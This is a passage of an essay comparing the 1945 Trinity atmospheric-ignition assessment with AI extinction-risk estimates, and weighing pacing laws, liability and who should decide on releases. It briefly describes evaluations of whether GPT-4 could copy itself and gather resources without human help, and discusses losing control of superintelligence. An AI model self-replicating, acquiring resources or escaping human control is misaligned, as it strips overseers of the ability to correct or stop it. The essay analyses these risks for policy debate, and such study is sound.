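According to The Guardian, Compton approved the Trinity test after calculating that the odds of a runaway reaction were slightly less than one in three million. Engels and colleagues call the story "apocryphal" and give the figure as $3 \times 10^{-5}$, or three in 100,000. Pearl Buck's article had said three in a million, so The Guardian's figure is too low by a factor of nine and the one from Engels and colleagues is too high by a factor of ten, a 90-fold difference between them.

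Compton probably never calculated a probability, and the physicists' energy balance did not produce one. An AI company that followed their example would look for a limit on what its system could do that held even under pessimistic assumptions, and might never mention a percentage. Tegmark is asking for a probability, which the physicists of 1945 did not provide. His request may still be sensible, but it needs a better defence than the Trinity precedent.

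### Two reports that asked for more research

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the end of LA-602 with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on its model GPT-4. LA-602 concludes that ignition is very unlikely but calls further work "highly desirable". OpenAI considered whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, judged that it "probably" could not yet, and added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Häggström writes that the people in charge went ahead in both cases.

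The comparison is weaker for Trinity because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote their caveat in 1946, after the test, so nobody at Trinity overrode it. OpenAI published its caveat with GPT-4, which makes GPT-4 the clearer example of a developer going ahead despite a gap in the evidence that it had itself pointed out.

Calls for further research are also so common in scientific reports that the similar wording proves little. The very different arguments that came before the caveats matter more. LA-602 relied on an upper limit for the energy that nitrogen could supply, while OpenAI relied on tests of what one model managed to do, which cannot show that it could do no more. GPT-4 caused no catastrophe, but that doesn't show that the tests would have detected a dangerous model.

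### The dispute over Zhao's comment

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI development. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that American companies could probably coordinate with each other and that an arms race with China was the greater threat. Zhao feared that rivals would take terrible risks, and thought the Manhattan Project had done so by testing the bomb while believing that the test could ignite the oxygen in the air.

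An August essay replied to Zhao by working through LA-602 step by step. It accepts that physicists raised the alarm, but rejects the claim that they set off the bomb without knowing whether everyone would die, arguing that physics had already settled the question.

The record supports the reply on what most of the physicists, especially Bethe, believed before the test. (Zhao also names the wrong fuel; the worry was about nitrogen.) But the reply makes the history look simpler than it was. Its evidence is mainly LA-602 and measurements from the 1970s, all from after the test. It also says the idea was dismissed on a blackboard at Los Alamos, but Bethe first argued against it at Berkeley, before the laboratory existed. Later remarks by Hawkins and Teller leave more room for doubt than the reply does.

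A fairer version of Zhao's sentence would say that the project tested the bomb after its own physicists had judged ignition to be ruled out, although nobody outside the project had checked their argument and nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses. That version is less alarming and a poor illustration of an arms race. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, and physicists who think they have excluded a danger are not gambling to beat a rival. Zhao's concern about China doesn't depend on the example. The employees' statement describes the competitive pressure directly, saying that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

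### What a number is good for

Giving a number makes it harder to be vague about the risk with words such as "small" or "acceptable". If someone puts the risk at 1 per cent, critics can ask which assumptions produce that figure and see how it changes under different ones. The 90 per cent figure is a poor estimate, but readers can still examine it this way because Engels and colleagues published their games and formulas, which show that it depends on the size of the gap and the choice of game.

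People can also compare an estimated risk with a limit. Engels and colleagues point out that the United States requires the rate of fatal aircraft accidents to be below one in 100,000 per hour, and the rate of core damage in nuclear reactors to be below one in 10,000 per year. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that people state their "Faust parameter", the largest probability of human extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of AI, and gives his own as 2 per cent.

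Häggström thinks that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. Like Kent, he multiplies probabilities by lives. A one in a million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he does not regard that sum alone as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He also warns against applying a limit to each model separately. If every release carried a fresh 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving $n$ of them would be

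$$0.98^n$$

which falls below one half at the 35th release. Engels and colleagues use the same formula to define a "half-life" of human control. It assumes that the risks are independent. If the danger came mostly from one shared unknown, such as whether current training methods can make any superintelligence safe, the first superintelligent systems would carry most of the risk and later ones would add less, as with the bomb tests.

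In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. He nevertheless joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

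That calculation takes 0.1 per cent to mean a tenth of a percentage point. It needs no estimate of the total risk, because the benefit is the same whether the risk falls from 30 to 29.9 per cent or from 1 to 0.9. But no one could measure so small a change either. Gowers' numbers give an undecided person a reason to pay attention to the subject, but they would be little help in deciding whether to release a particular model.

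### Estimates that answer different questions

The published estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty:

| Source of the estimate | Probability | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Negligible | Losing control of superintelligence |
| Alex Bates, contest essay | About 1.6% | Catastrophe from out-of-control AI |
| Evan Hubinger, researcher at Anthropic | More than 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
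| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, in 2023 | 10–20% | Losing control, as Engels and colleagues report it |
| Max Tegmark | 90% | Losing control of superintelligence |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes and periods, as the right-hand column shows. People could lose control of an AI without dying out, and an estimate for the next decade has to allow for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence by then. Reports of one person's view also differ. Häggström, citing another interview from the same year, gives Amodei's range as 10 to 25 per cent.

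The remaining disagreement is about the model. *Dissolving AI Risk* was Bates's entry in a contest whose organizers treated a shift to 7 or 35 per cent as a major change of view, and its estimate was well below both figures. Bates argues that averages are misleading when the inputs are uncertain by several powers of ten, and that the true risk is more likely than not under 3 per cent. Suppose there is a three in four chance that the risk is 0.1 per cent and a one in four chance that it is 30 per cent. The risk is then probably tiny, but the average is 7.6 per cent. Someone who has to decide whether to go ahead and cannot find out which figure is right should use the average, because the bad case contributes nearly all the expected deaths.

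The numbers can still be useful despite such disagreement, depending on the limit. Under Compton's limit of three in a million, even Bates's estimate is about 5,000 times too high, so there would be no need to settle whether the true risk is 2 per cent or 90. Only someone who agreed with LeCun could approve the system. Under Aaronson's limit of 2 per cent, Bates would allow it and Hubinger would not, so the decision would depend on a disagreement that nobody knows how to resolve.

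*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on these forecasts. It grants that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but notes that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about an alien invasion. The comparison is a fair warning against taking every imaginable disaster seriously, but it is imperfect because companies are actually trying to build superintelligence. The paper's objection to spurious precision is stronger. A figure such as 1.6 per cent looks like a measurement, and officials who see it beside an aircraft accident rate may forget that the accident rate comes from flight records and the forecast from judgement.

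The science writer Philip Ball objects more to the framing than to the figures. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he recounts how Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, told a BBC presenter that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter could only express shock. Ball thinks journalists assume too readily that the people who build the technology know best, letting the industry set the terms of the debate. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) also argues that talk of extinction lets executives avoid questions about data centres and military uses.

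Ball is right that an insider's percentage is not evidence by itself, and Compton's figure shows how long people can keep repeating such a number because they trust its author. But that is a reason to demand the calculation behind it, as Tegmark does. The danger may still be real even if someone has a motive to exaggerate it and other harms exist.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on how carefully people build and govern it, and rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Atmospheric ignition was different, because no choice at Los Alamos could have changed how air behaves. The dependence on human choices also makes "constant" a misleading name for what Tegmark wants to calculate. A company could still estimate the risk separately for each way of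 proceeding, which would be more useful than a single figure.

Two months earlier, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had called for slower progress so that work on safety could keep up. The November essay outlines a law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes its main provisions:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
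- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
- The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was "unacceptable".
- For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait.

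Amodei opposes a general pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. OpenAI's leaders made a parallel proposal on the same day. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), they want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and they want companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

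The waiting period gives people time to examine one model before it helps to build the next. That is useful whether the risk is 1 per cent or 50, so nobody has to agree on a probability first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it started in January 2027 and covered every improvement. Anthropic's voluntary trial of a 14-day wait would gain about two weeks if the company kept it up. These are middle values from a very uncertain model, but they suggest that the rule would gain much less time than the "many years" Lifland thinks necessary.

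The power to block a model needs a standard, but the wording Lifland quotes does not define "unacceptable" as a percentage. He supports the power but expects disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is immature. With a numerical limit, the disputes would be about the risk estimate instead, and a company with billions at stake would have a strong reason to argue for a low one.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many small, specialized models that businesses use cannot. The economics are sound, since an assessment that cost 10 million dollars would hardly matter to a company spending billions on a model but could ruin a start-up. However, the plan is aimed at frontier models,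 so the small ones would be exempt unless the law defined "frontier" broadly. Some safety advocates would want a broad definition, because anyone can download certain smaller models and remove their safeguards. Such a definition would make Sacks's objection much stronger.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead. Liability works for harms where the victim can still sue and the company can pay. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to avoid a disaster that would cost far more, and no victims could sue after human extinction.

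### Who would decide

| | Who estimates the danger | Who checks the estimate | Who can stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, 1945 | Physicists building the bomb | Colleagues on the same project | The army and its civilian superiors |
| Tegmark's proposal | AI companies | Other companies, by comparing results | Governments, if they agree on rules |
| Amodei's plan | AI companies | Official or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company | The government |
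| Sacks's alternative | AI companies | Courts, after harm has occurred | AI companies |

In every row the builders make the first estimate, since they know most about what they are building, but the proposals differ over what happens next. Amodei's plan is closest to what Kent wanted for physics experiments, because people with no stake in the result would join the assessment beforehand. It would also put the question to a government, whereas there is no sign that anyone told President Truman about the ignition risk. Sacks's position is closest to what was done in 1945. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the alarm was "becoming a panic". VandeHei and Allen found that Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks between Amodei's first essay and early December.

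An American law would not bind a laboratory in China, which was Zhao's concern. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. A proof that air could burn would have stopped every government, but a 10 per cent estimate would not stop them from building AI as long as each side could believe that its own system was the safe one.

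The Manhattan Project could not have asked any of the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 about ignition without revealing the bomb. Such secrecy does not prevent a public decision about AI, but it is unclear what consent would mean. Häggström points out that giving every person a veto would prohibit almost any large project, while anything less exposes some people to a risk they refused. He would settle for elections in which the risk from AI was a central issue and voters understood it.
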